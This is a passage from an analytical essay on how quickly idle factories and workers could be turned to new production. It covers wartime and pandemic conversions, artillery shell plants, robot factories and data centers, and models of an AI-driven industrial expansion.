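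Most other countries relied on imports. American mask imports rose more than fifteenfold within three months, according to the OECD, and most of the increase came from China. Gereffi puts Chinese exports from March to May at over 70 billion masks, more than triple world production in 2019.

### Vaccines and regulatory approval

Refitting a vaccine plant in Marburg, Germany, took longer than either of these conversions but saved more time. BioNTech, the German company that developed a coronavirus vaccine with Pfizer, agreed to buy the plant from Novartis in September 2020. The plant already made biological drugs and had about 300 trained employees. BioNTech installed equipment for its mRNA vaccine and started the first batch in February 2021. The European Medicines Agency approved production there on March 26, and the first doses followed in April, seven months after the purchase agreement.

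A new vaccine plant usually takes five years or more. That figure isn't fully comparable with BioNTech's conversion time, because it reflects peacetime budgets and ordinary regulatory queues, and a company building from scratch in an emergency would also have hurried. Still, BioNTech avoided most of the slowest work because the clean rooms, air and water systems, permits and staff were already in place.

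Regulators have to approve the plant as well as the vaccine, because a small change in the process can alter a biological product in ways that are hard to detect. A manufacturer that adds a plant has to make trial batches and show that they match the original. At Marburg this took about six weeks. The regulator could move quickly because it already knew the vaccine and gave the application priority.

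For a similar reason, approval was a smaller obstacle for ventilators. GM planned from the start to build machines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared, according to General Motors' *Ventec Life Systems and GM Partner to Mass Produce Critical Care Ventilators* (2020). A carmaker with its own design would have had to prove the design was safe before hospitals could use it. In March 2020 the FDA also let manufacturers change suppliers and materials without waiting for a new clearance.

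Vaccine makers also competed for scarce inputs, including the lipids (fatty molecules) that enclose the mRNA. According to the OECD, coronavirus vaccines displaced other vaccines only temporarily, when some major producers, such as the European Union, exported fewer of them. By that measure, most of the extra output added to the total vaccine supply.

### American artillery shells

The 155 mm shell is the standard artillery round of the United States and its NATO allies. One plant forges the steel body and another fills it with explosive. Before 2022 the U.S. Army produced about 14,000 rounds a month. It set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025 and spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). By March 2026 output had more than doubled, to 36,000 a month, but was little more than a third of the goal.

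The steel bodies were the main limit, as the Defense Department's inspector general concluded in a July 2026 report. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant:

| Plant | Type | Monthly target | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | Old Army plant, being modernized | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | Existing plant | 21,000 | 21,000 |
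| Ingersoll, Canada | Existing plant | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | New plant | 30,000 | 0 |

The outputs add up to 46,000 bodies, 10,000 more than the reported total of 36,000. The two Pennsylvania plants account for 36,000, so the reported total may leave out Canadian output.

The Scranton works were railroad repair shops before the Army took them over and equipped them to make shells during the Korean War. Workers there still shape hot steel in large forging presses. General Dynamics, which runs the plant, had a proven method and an experienced workforce, but problems upgrading the equipment kept output at less than half the target. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, reports that officials at Scranton also complained to the inspector general about the company's maintenance and timeliness. Modernizing a plant while it is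 running can therefore be slow, even if the product stays the same.

The Mesquite plant was supposed to be faster because it would not have to wait for new forging equipment. In late 2022 General Dynamics offered the Army a production line that a Turkish company, Repkon, already had available. But Repkon had designed the line for the M107, an older shell made of a different steel, and the Army wanted the longer, heavier M795. The Army ordered three lines anyway, calling the project a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity."

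The Army skipped several checks to save time. It did not invite competing proposals, its inspectors never saw a complete line in operation, and General Dynamics did not have to show beforehand that the equipment could make the newer shell, according to a ProPublica investigation. The Army replied that it could not run formal tests until all the machinery was in place, and that it had chosen General Dynamics for the company's unique experience with shells.

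The plant opened in May 2024, 18 months after the contract. Former workers told ProPublica that robot arms caught fire or swung into other machines, that presses misshaped nearly every shell, and that the foundations seemed to be sinking. In August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. By March 2026, 40 months after the contract, the plant had not made any shell bodies that met the specifications. The inspector general puts the cost to the Army at $469 million, while the Army told ProPublica it was $533 million. General Dynamics says ProPublica's article misrepresents what happened.

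The Army ordered the Turkish equipment to shorten the wait for machines, but lost far more time trying to make it work. General Dynamics is now replacing most of it with traditional machines like those at Scranton and is investing $200 million of its own. The company expects to start production in 2027, and the Army expects 20,000 shell bodies a month. If the Army had ordered conventional equipment in 2022, it might well have had working lines by 2026.

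Mesquite's failure accounts for less than half of the shortfall. If the plant had met its target, total output would have been about 66,000 a month, still well below 100,000. The Army expected the other three plants to reach 71,000 a month by September 2026. It wants another 9,000 a month from new suppliers by December 2028.

The inspector general's findings don't point to labor as the main cause either. At Mesquite, many employees had so little to do that they brought in crossword books. Equipment problems held back the two plants with the largest shell shortfalls. Shortages of materials and labor may still be the biggest obstacles to raising output across the defense industry, as Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said at a committee hearing in March 2025 (*Defense Mobilization in the 21st Century*).

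The Army has made more progress on filling the shells. It has opened a new plant in Parsons, Kansas, is adding another in Arkansas, and is modernizing its plant in Iowa. It expects these plants to handle 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027, but they will need enough steel bodies to use that capacity. In August 2025, the Army awarded a $635 million contract for a new production complex in Iowa, and it broke ground in July 2026, according to *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa* (Chambers, 2026). The complex will replace a Second World War production line.

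The slow ramp matters because gifts to Ukraine, foreign sales and training have reduced American stocks by more than 3.6 million shells. At 36,000 a month, replacing them would take over eight years, even if the Army fired none in the meantime. The problem extends to other munitions. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

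### New German and old Russian capacity

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, built a shell plant about the same size as Mesquite with far less trouble. It broke ground at Unterlüß, in northern Germany, in February 2024 and opened the plant 18 months later, in August 2025. The company planned to make 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 (about 29,000 a month) in 2027. On that schedule, the plant will take roughly three years from ground-breaking to full production, slightly longer than the wartime average for an American aircraft assembly plant.

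Rheinmetall built the new factory hall at Unterlüß, where it had been making and testing weapons for more than a century, so the plant is closer to an extension than to a greenfield plant. Rheinmetall had experienced staff nearby and already knew the product well, advantages that Mesquite's Turkish production lines lacked.

Russia increased its arms output mainly by using what the Soviet Union had left behind. Arms companies added shifts, reopened closed production lines and refurbished stored weapons. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2024 that Russia was delivering about 1,500 tanks a year to its forces, about 80 percent of them old vehicles from storage. They expected Russia to make 1.3 million 152 mm shells in 2024, up from 1 million in 2023.

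Even the lower figure equals more than 80,000 shells a month, over twice the American output of March 2026. Russia achieved this even as unemployment fell below 3 percent in 2024 and was close to 2 percent in 2025. Arms factories attracted workers with higher wages, so much of the extra labor came from other employers. Russia therefore relied on both idle plant and diverted labor.

This approach appears to have a limit. According to Watling and Reynolds, Russia's defense ministry did not expect to raise shell output much further without new factories and more raw materials, which would take over five years. Refurbishment also slows as the best stored vehicles run out. Russia's central bank raised its interest rate to 21 percent in October 2024 to fight inflation, and economic growth fell from more than 4 percent in 2024 to about 1 percent in 2025. High interest rates contributed to that slowdown,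 so it doesn't prove that arms factories had reached maximum output.

### Car and rail plants in arms production

Falling demand for some civilian products has left some German factories with spare capacity. In February 2025 the tank maker KNDS agreed to take over Alstom's railcar plant in Görlitz and use it to make parts for the Leopard 2 tank and other armored vehicles, but not complete tanks. The companies planned to hand over the plant in stages while Alstom finished its rail work. Railcars and armored vehicles both require welding large steel structures, and KNDS gets experienced welders as well as a building.

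The outlook for car plants is less certain. Volkswagen plans to stop building cars at its Osnabrück plant in 2027, and the head of Rheinmetall said in March 2025 that the site would be well suited to military work. Besides a suitable building, an arms company needs orders that last long enough to pay for the new equipment, a point American carmakers insisted on in 1940.

The US Army has begun turning some of its depots and arsenals into drone factories. These sites once made tank parts and artillery shells, according to *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025). Converting an old plant to make small drones is easier than converting it to make tanks or shells, because workers can assemble the drones from purchased motors, batteries and electronics. The supply of those components is then likely to limit production.

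The House Appropriations Committee has proposed a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a group of civilian companies that would prepare in peacetime to switch to defense production. Wanek supports the idea but considers the proposed $131 million far too little to have a lasting effect. He suggests that the companies could mass-produce simple items themselves and make parts for complex weapons as subcontractors. Carmakers played a similar subcontracting role for bomber plants in the 1940s.

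### Which products suited converted plants

The table compares how long each project took to deliver something usable. The starting points differ, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Product and plant | What was already there | Time to first usable output |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, BYD | Building, workers, machine-making skills | A few weeks |
| Ventilators, GM | Electronics plant, workers, suppliers, a cleared design | 1 month from the first call |
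| Vaccine, Marburg | Clean rooms, trained staff, an approved vaccine | 7 months from the purchase agreement |
| Shells, Mesquite | Machines designed for an older shell | None after 40 months |

Car-parts plants were well suited to making ventilators because the work was mostly assembly. GM and Ford could buy the parts, set up workstations and train people quickly, without large new machines. Their experience with suppliers was probably more useful than their buildings. Relying on suppliers also delayed Ford when it could not get enough parts.

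Masks need special machines, but an equipment maker could copy them in a week. The Marburg plant was suitable for BioNTech because its old and new products needed similar clean conditions and skills. An ordinary factory would have been much less useful, however many workers it had.

Making shell bodies requires heavy presses, furnaces and precise control over the steel, none of which a car-assembly plant normally has. A converted factory can forge them, as the old railroad shops at Scranton have done for more than 70 years, but only after the right presses are installed and workers have learned to run them.

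## Plants and workers available for an AI-driven expansion

At the end of 2026, the United States has some idle factory capacity but few unemployed workers. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Manufacturers used 77.1 percent of their capacity in October, according to the annual revision of the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). The workweek and the share of women in the table below come from the October edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

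| | 1940 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 14.6% | 4.0% |
| Rise in employment if all the unemployed found work | 17% | 4% |
| Capacity utilization | 82% (steel only) | 77% (all manufacturing) |
| Average factory workweek | 38.1 hours | 40.5 hours |
| Women's share of workers | about 25% of the labor force | about 50% of payroll jobs |

Manufacturers are using 77.1 percent of their capacity, so full use of existing plants would in theory raise output by about 30 percent. The actual gain would probably be smaller. Returning to the late-1980s peak of 85.5 percent, a Federal Reserve figure, would add only 11 percent. Capacity is also growing slowly, by about half a percent a year since 2023, compared with a long-run average of 2 percent.

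Labor is much scarcer than in 1940. If unemployment fell to its wartime low of 1.2 percent, employers would gain about 4.8 million workers, a 3 percent increase in employment. In October, 7.1 million people were unemployed, and another 6.0 million wanted a job but were not looking or not available. Hiring everyone in both groups would raise employment by 8 percent, still less than half the 1940 figure. Only 1.6 million of the 6.0 million had looked for work in the past year and could have started.

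New entrants, who supplied more than half of the additional people between 1940 and 1944, would also be harder to find. Women already hold half of payroll jobs. The labor force shrank by a million over the past year, and in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker describes net immigration as near zero. Returning to the 1944 factory workweek of 45.2 hours would help somewhat, giving manufacturers 12 percent more hours from the same staff.

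### Night shifts and half-empty car plants

Official capacity figures are based on a normal work schedule, so the utilization rate doesn't count the extra output factories could get by running machines at night. But factories would run short of workers before machines. American manufacturers employ almost 13 million workers, so a second crew of the same size would require nearly twice as many people as are now unemployed. Many steel mills, chemical plants and chip factories already run around the clock, so the number needed would be lower, but running factories at night nationwide would still require either workers diverted from other jobs or much more automation. Robots that could load machines and move parts at night would therefore be useful in existing factories long before any new ones were built.

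Car plants appear to have more spare capacity than the manufacturing average. Chinese plants used about half their capacity to build 27.5 million cars in 2024, according to the research firm Gasgoo. The Chinese government put the figure at 72 percent. The two estimates may differ in whether they count plants that have closed or lost most of their staff. In Europe, Bloomberg found that almost a third of the five largest carmakers' main plants used less than half their capacity in 2023.

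In the United States, output of motor vehicles and parts was 0.8 percent lower in September 2026 than a year earlier, so carmakers had no obvious need for more space. Some lines were mostly idle, including the one that made Tesla's Model S and Model X, which ran at less than 30 percent of capacity, according to *Inside Tesla's Fremont Factory*, a blog post by the car accessories seller Basenor. Reuther had estimated in 1940 that the American car industry was using no more than half of its capacity. The objection to his plan, that spare hours on a car line are useful only if the machines suit the new product, applies here too.

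### People whose work AI takes over

AI could also free up workers for factories. If software takes over an accountant's work, the accountant can move to a factory and the accounting still gets done. In this respect, displaced workers are more like the unemployed of 1940 than the car workers of 1942, whose move to war work meant giving up car production.

Official employment figures don't yet show a clear movement of this kind. Professional and business services have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the information industry lost 33,000 between August and October 2026.

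Suppose the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. AI might be the cause, but many employers also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then faced much higher interest rates, which could have reduced hiring too. The size of the gap would also depend on whether the old trend could have continued with so little immigration.

Even if AI had caused the whole gap of 1.5 million missing jobs, it could have left far fewer people idle. If companies hired fewer people rather than laying anyone off, many of the people they didn't hire probably found other work. Unemployment in October was 2.6 percent among college graduates, compared with 3.8 percent among high school graduates who had not gone to college. For unemployment to return to its 1940 rate, about 18 million more Americans would have to be unemployed, 12 times the number of missing jobs in this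 example. AI has not displaced that many people so far, though it may in the future.

Displaced office workers would also have to learn very different jobs. *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis by the research organization Forethought, predicts that rapid physical growth will begin with AI directing human workers and making them more productive. An AI system that watches a beginner through a camera and explains each step could plausibly shorten training, much as wartime shipyards did by dividing a trade into single repeated tasks. It would help less with work that takes years of practice, such as precise toolmaking, and it wouldn't make people strong enough for heavy work such as laying pipe. Whether workers take these jobs would also depend on pay, location and willingness to move.

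A narrow ramp would need few of these people. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, estimate that factories able to assemble 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. The combined total is at most 2.3 percent of the Americans now unemployed. Most of the factory jobs would not require advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction. The estimate leaves out the workers who would make the motors, gears and other parts.

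### Tesla's robot line at Fremont

Tesla is already converting part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to make Optimus, its humanoid robot. In late January 2026, chief executive Elon Musk said the company would stop making the Model S and Model X there and use the space for the robots. The target was a million robots a year, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). The rest of the factory still makes the Model 3 and Model Y, according to the City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026).

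The last Model S and X cars left Tesla's Fremont line around May 10. Tesla then took 46 days to remove the line and planned to finish converting it to build Optimus robots in about four months, according to Basenor's *Tesla Tears Down Fremont Model S/X Line to Build 1M Optimus Robots*. On October 21, less than six months after the last car, Tesla announced that Optimus production had begun. It called this stage an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

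That is faster than the 23 months it took to convert a car-engine factory to aircraft engines in the 1940s, but the wartime figure measures the time to full operation. Musk now expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes, which would be 17 to 20 months after the car line closed. His earlier forecasts are a reason for caution, since in January 2025 he predicted 10,000 robots that year, and a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek.

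Tesla was building several hundred robots a week in late September, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). At 500 a week, it would make 26,000 a year and would have to increase output 38-fold to reach its target of a million. The robots' hands were breaking, suppliers could not keep up, and the software handled unfamiliar tasks poorly. Tesla might deliver the first robots to customers in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026).

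Tesla reused its Fremont building for Optimus robots but not the car line. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Musk told investors in July that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale because "everything on the robot is new" and it had no existing supply chain. Fremont is therefore more like the British stove factories, whose machinery had no war use, than the eyelet factory that could make rivets on almost the same machines.

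Tesla is also building a second Optimus plant on an extended site in Texas and expects it to start production around the summer of 2027, according to Digital Today. If it does, the converted space at Fremont will have started about nine months before the new building. But Tesla expects large-scale output at Fremont only after the Texas plant has opened, so the earlier start may mainly help it find and fix problems.

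### A data center in an appliance factory

xAI, the AI company that Musk founded in 2023, saved more time by reusing an old factory. In 2024 it turned a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center. xAI says it was told that the project would take 24 months, but that it finished the first stage, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days and doubled the number of chips in another 92.

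A greenfield data center from the same period took about three times as long to reach a similar point. In June 2024, builders broke ground in Abilene, Texas, on the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, and Oracle began delivering racks of chips there a year later. The comparison is rough because the Abilene site was designed to be several times larger, and racks still need installation and testing after they arrive.

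The factory in Memphis gave xAI a roof, a large floor and an industrial site. It did not provide enough electricity. The local grid could at first supply only a small part of what 100,000 chips needed, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines, which led to a long dispute with residents and environmental groups over pollution and permits. The chips came from Nvidia, whose factories were already making them and had many other buyers. For a data center,

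time to first use = max(building, power, chips) + installation and testing.

Using an old factory shortened only the time xAI needed to get a building. It still needed the turbines and a large allocation of chips to put the building to use.

The supply of chips limits how much a country could gain by converting more factories into data centers. American chip output was already growing much faster than manufacturing as a whole, rising by 20 percent in the year to September 2026 compared with 1 percent, according to the Federal Reserve. A closed appliance factory can't make chips, which require clean rooms and highly specialized machines.

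Electric and gas utilities used 71.7 percent of their capacity in 2025, compared with a long-run average of 84.1 percent, and the Federal Reserve expects their capacity to grow by 4.5 percent in 2026. But much of the spare capacity is reserved for the hottest and coldest days, when electricity demand peaks. A data center that runs constantly could use it the rest of the time only if it could cut its demand or switch to its own generators during the peaks.

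### A billion robots a year from car plants

Much larger conversions appear in forecasts of what would happen if robots could do most physical work. In 2025, Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. His calculation is based on weight:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms.
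2. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight of robots would be 1.7 billion.
3. Todd assumes that factories would be half as efficient at making robots, which leaves about 840 million, or roughly a billion.
4. Car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War, so he suggests that this conversion might take less than five.

He also explains that people would want so many because robots could become much cheaper than human labor. A humanoid costs about $100,000 today. If each doubling of production lowered the cost by 20 percent, ten doublings would bring it to about $10,000. A robot at that price, working around the clock for three years, would cost 40 cents an hour for the hardware. Maintenance might double that, and electricity would add a few cents. The average American private-sector worker earns $38 an hour. Todd applies this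 comparison only to robots that can replace people, and thinks today's robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler.

Todd presents a billion robots a year as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks people who know manufacturing to correct it. He expects growth to take much longer without car factories. If output started at about 10,000 robots a year and doubled every year, it would take 17 years to reach a billion a year.

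Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reached a similar figure in a comment on the estimate. He guessed that with only humans in charge, but with the urgency of a world war, robot production might grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He based this on his impression that combat aircraft production grew tenfold in the first year or two of the wartime ramp and then roughly doubled each year. But that pattern would give a much lower result, since one tenfold year followed by four doublings would raise production from 10,000 robots to 1.6 million.

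American munitions output grew about thirtyfold between 1939 and 1944, which also falls far short of the robot estimate's tenfold growth every year for five years, a 100,000-fold increase. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an industry that starts with almost nothing can grow very fast just by opening its first real factories. A better test of the estimate is whether car plants could make that many robots at all.

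Weight is a poor measure of the work needed to build a robot. Much of a car's weight is sheet metal that a press shapes in seconds, while a robot has dozens of small joints, each with its own motor, gears and sensors. The joints need far more machining and assembly per kilogram. A reader of Todd's essay suggested assuming twice as much effort per kilogram for robots as for cars, and Todd agreed this was reasonable.

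An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, based on a discounted version of Agility Robotics' target for its plant, while car factories make about 0.1 vehicles. At those rates, the space that now produces 90 million cars a year would produce about 81 million robots, a twelfth of Todd's billion. This may be too low, since robots are small and later factories could pack their lines more tightly. It may also be too high, because Agility's plant currently makes no more than 500 robots a year, less than a tenth of the assumed rate.

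Another objection is that people would still want cars. Converting only half of the plants would halve the number of robots, which is a small change in an estimate this rough, but it would still greatly affect car buyers and workers. The War Production Board ordered the industry to stop making cars in 1942, but no government has given such an order now. If Gasgoo's estimate of China's spare capacity is right, that capacity alone would provide enough floor space to make about 25 million robots a year.

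The most serious objection is that robot makers would lack suppliers. A manufacturing specialist who commented on Todd's essay wrote that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, and he expected a similar network for robots to take 20 years to build. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* partly supports him. It reports that actuators, which move a robot's joints, are the robot's most expensive parts and have some of the least developed suppliers. But it also points out that electric cars use many of the same kinds of motors, magnets and bearings, so not all the suppliers would have to start from nothing.

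Batteries look like a smaller problem. At 2 kilowatt-hours per robot, a billion robots a year would need 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, about what the world already makes in a year. Battery makers would have to double their output, which is a large task. In a reply to his readers, Todd passed on a suggestion that a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current lithium production, but this calculation implies a much smaller increase.

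Kokotajlo expected a much faster conversion if superintelligent AI directed it. He imagined an AI that studied decades of data from carmakers and robot companies, spent a week planning how to refit existing factories, and had them producing a million robots a year six months later. He guessed that output would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. He doubted that bottlenecks would prevent this because some companies already move much faster than others. He wrote that SpaceX seems to go about five times as fast as its competitor Blue Origin.

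Better planning could save a lot of time, especially in the engineering and tooling that made wartime model changes so slow. But SpaceX and Blue Origin can buy from the same suppliers, so comparing them doesn't show how fast a whole industry could grow if every manufacturer needed thousands of times as many gears at once. Todd guesses that superintelligence would make the ramp two to ten times faster than past ones.

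### The limit set by gears

Epoch AI's estimate starts from the parts. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months, although Denain and Rivière doubt that this pace will last because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They compared the parts in a fairly simple humanoid with current world production of each part. The results show how many robots each could support if no other industry used any:

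| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The robot in the estimate uses six planetary ones, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, which gives the limit of 500,000 robots a year. A billion robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times current annual output. Even production of servo motors, the most plentiful part in the table, would have to increase 220-fold.

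Tesla's target for Fremont alone is twice the limit set by the supply of planetary reducers. The comparison isn't exact, because Tesla can choose a different mix of parts, but the design of its Optimus robot may make the shortage worse. Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies adopted hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

Reducer makers can expand production. They work to micrometer tolerances but don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 under current plans and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase possible if demand suddenly jumped. Plants that make gearboxes for gasoline cars may suit this work better than assembly plants, since they already have gear-cutting machines and workers who can use them. Those machines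 would have to be tested part by part to see if they are precise enough, as with the car lathes that Reuther and Geschelin argued about.

Factories are the other limit on expansion. Outside China, a new plant usually takes two years or more, while converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, converted its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. In China, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months, and 6 to 9 at best, so converting an old car plant saves much less time there. Since China also has many of the parts suppliers, its idle car plants may matter less to a rapid increase in robot production than its ability to build new factories.

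To combine these limits, Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and ask how many humanoids the world could be making a year by the end of 2030:

- 1.5 to 3 million looks clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time.
- More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably simple designs.

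Todd allowed five years rather than three. If output then grew for two more years as fast as American fighter or tank production did during the war, by a factor of 2.8 or 4.5 a year, the plausible range would reach roughly 40 million to 200 million by the end of 2032, still 5 to 25 times lower than a billion. Both estimates start with human engineers and managers, and neither counts robots helping to build more robots, which could raise output considerably in the later years.

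The gap also depends on the kind of robot. Robots in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need hands with 50 actuators, and better software has sometimes allowed simple grippers to do precise work. Four-legged robots need fewer small gears, so Denain and Rivière's central estimate for them is higher, at 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. Drones depend even less on special factories or scarce parts, and Denain and Rivière consider 100 to 200 million a year achievable by the same date.

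## Models of an AI-driven expansion without slack

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, models an economy in which robots help build more robots. Binder assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, so growth no longer depends on finding more workers or on how many people are unemployed. Growth is limited by how quickly factories, mines and power plants can produce more factories, mines and power plants.

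### An automated sector that builds itself

Binder first imagines investors building a fully automated sector from nothing. The rest of the economy supplies it with some goods each year, and it reinvests everything it produces:

dK/dt = rK + sY

K is the automated sector's capital, and Y is the existing economy's annual output, which stays constant. The share s is the fraction of Y that the existing economy diverts. The rate r is how fast automated capital could grow by itself if the sector reinvested all of its output.

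If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY/r)(e^(rt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated sector also produces Y. If each dollar of annual output requires k dollars of capital, the sector needs K = kY to do that. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/r) ln(1 + rk/s).

About 13 percent of American GDP goes into physical capital, including housing. If all of it went to the automated sector, with r = 0.6 a year and k = 3, output would double in (1/0.6) × ln(1 + 1.8/0.13) ≈ 4.5 years. If the sector received only 0.1 percent of GDP, doubling would take 12.5 years. Binder gives about five years and about twelve for these two cases.

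Cutting the diverted share by a factor of 130 makes the doubling take less than three times as long, because once capital is growing exponentially, starting with half as much adds only one doubling time of the automated sector, or about 14 months. The rate r matters much more. The first case would take 6.9 years instead of 4.5 if r were 0.3, and 23 years (k/s) if automated capital could not reproduce itself at all.

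The simple model overestimates how much output the existing economy can divert. As Binder points out elsewhere, most investment today replaces capital that has worn out. If the existing economy diverted all 13 percent, its own factories would gradually wear out and Y would not stay constant. Diverting half as much would raise the doubling time to 5.6 years. The diverted goods also have to be suitable for building industrial capital such as steel mills.

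### The model with 71 sectors

Binder's main model deals with this problem by using input-output tables, the government's record of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. For each industry,

output = inputs for other industries + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption.

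An economy would grow at its fastest possible steady rate if nobody consumed anything and its industries were in one particular mix. For example, suppose an economy makes only machines and needs $100 of them in place to produce $100 of machines a year. If it uses up $40 of that output as materials and loses $10 to wear, the remaining $50 adds to its stock of machines, so it can grow by 50 percent a year. Binder's 71-sector calculation for the United States gives a rate of 0.53 a year with plants running as they do now, which doubles output in about 16 months. If plants run around the clock, the rate is 0.71 and output doubles in about 12 months.

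A cruder estimate by Forethought gives a similar result. American manufacturers held about twice as much capital in 2022 as the value they added that year, so they would need about two years to reproduce that capital. This isn't independent support, because Forethought credits the approach partly to Binder.

The United States can't start growing at the maximum rate immediately because it has the wrong mix of industries. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how far the mix would have to change:

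| Sector | Share of output now | Share at the fastest steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Binder models the change with a planner who decides at every moment how fully to use each industry and where to add capital. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, and consumers keep getting what they get today. Given enough time, the planner first moves the economy toward its fastest-growing mix, almost regardless of the final goal. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem. The planner is like a driver on a long trip, who takes the highway whatever the destination and leaves it only near the end.

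Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and it is the slowest of the important sectors to expand:

| | Energy output doubles | Reaches four times | Reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as they do now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy is already a large part of the economy, and each additional unit takes a lot of capital. Even if robots and computing were free, the first doubling would take 4.1 years instead of 4.3.

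Running plants around the clock saves almost two years. Unused machine hours at night therefore provide much of the spare capacity that idle factories provided in 1940, but workers or robots have to staff the night shifts. Binder assumes that one robot working day and night replaces about four workers, so it would take a little over 3 million robots to replace a second crew of almost 13 million people in American factories. Making those robots would take one to two years at the output that Epoch AI considers clearly achievable by the end of 2030, but the 2.4-year figure assumes that the night shifts are running from the start.

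### Waiting for new plants

In the figures so far, new capital starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. A six-month construction lag lengthens the first doubling of energy from 2.4 years to 4.1, and a one-year lag lengthens it to 5.6.

A half-year lag thus costs 1.7 years, more than three times its own length. A new power plant needs turbines, the turbine maker may first need a larger factory, and that factory needs machine tools. Each step has its own wait. Lags also reduce the growth rate permanently. In the simplest case, which Binder works through in the third part of the series, capital that takes τ years to build grows at a rate g that satisfies

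g = r × e^(−gτ).

With r = 0.8 and a half-year lag, g is about 0.6. Doubling r to 1.6 raises g only to about 0.98, because producing machines faster doesn't shorten the wait before they start working.

Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for an economy with robots building around the clock. Because builders spend money gradually, he estimates that the average dollar is tied up for about half the construction time, so a lag of half a year corresponds to a one-year project. Large factories usually take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

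By the same rule, an American aircraft plant of the 1940s that took 18 months to produce its first plane had an average lag of about nine months. With that lag, the first doubling would take about five years if half of all output went to investment. Even that is optimistic, because the wartime plants still had to work up to full production after the first plane.

### Why old factories save so little time

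The American economy has about $50 trillion of buildings, machines and other fixed assets, and it would not need all of them in their present form. Binder therefore lets the planner in his model demolish or convert existing capital and put what is recovered to other uses. Even if almost everything were recoverable, which he considers unrealistic, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

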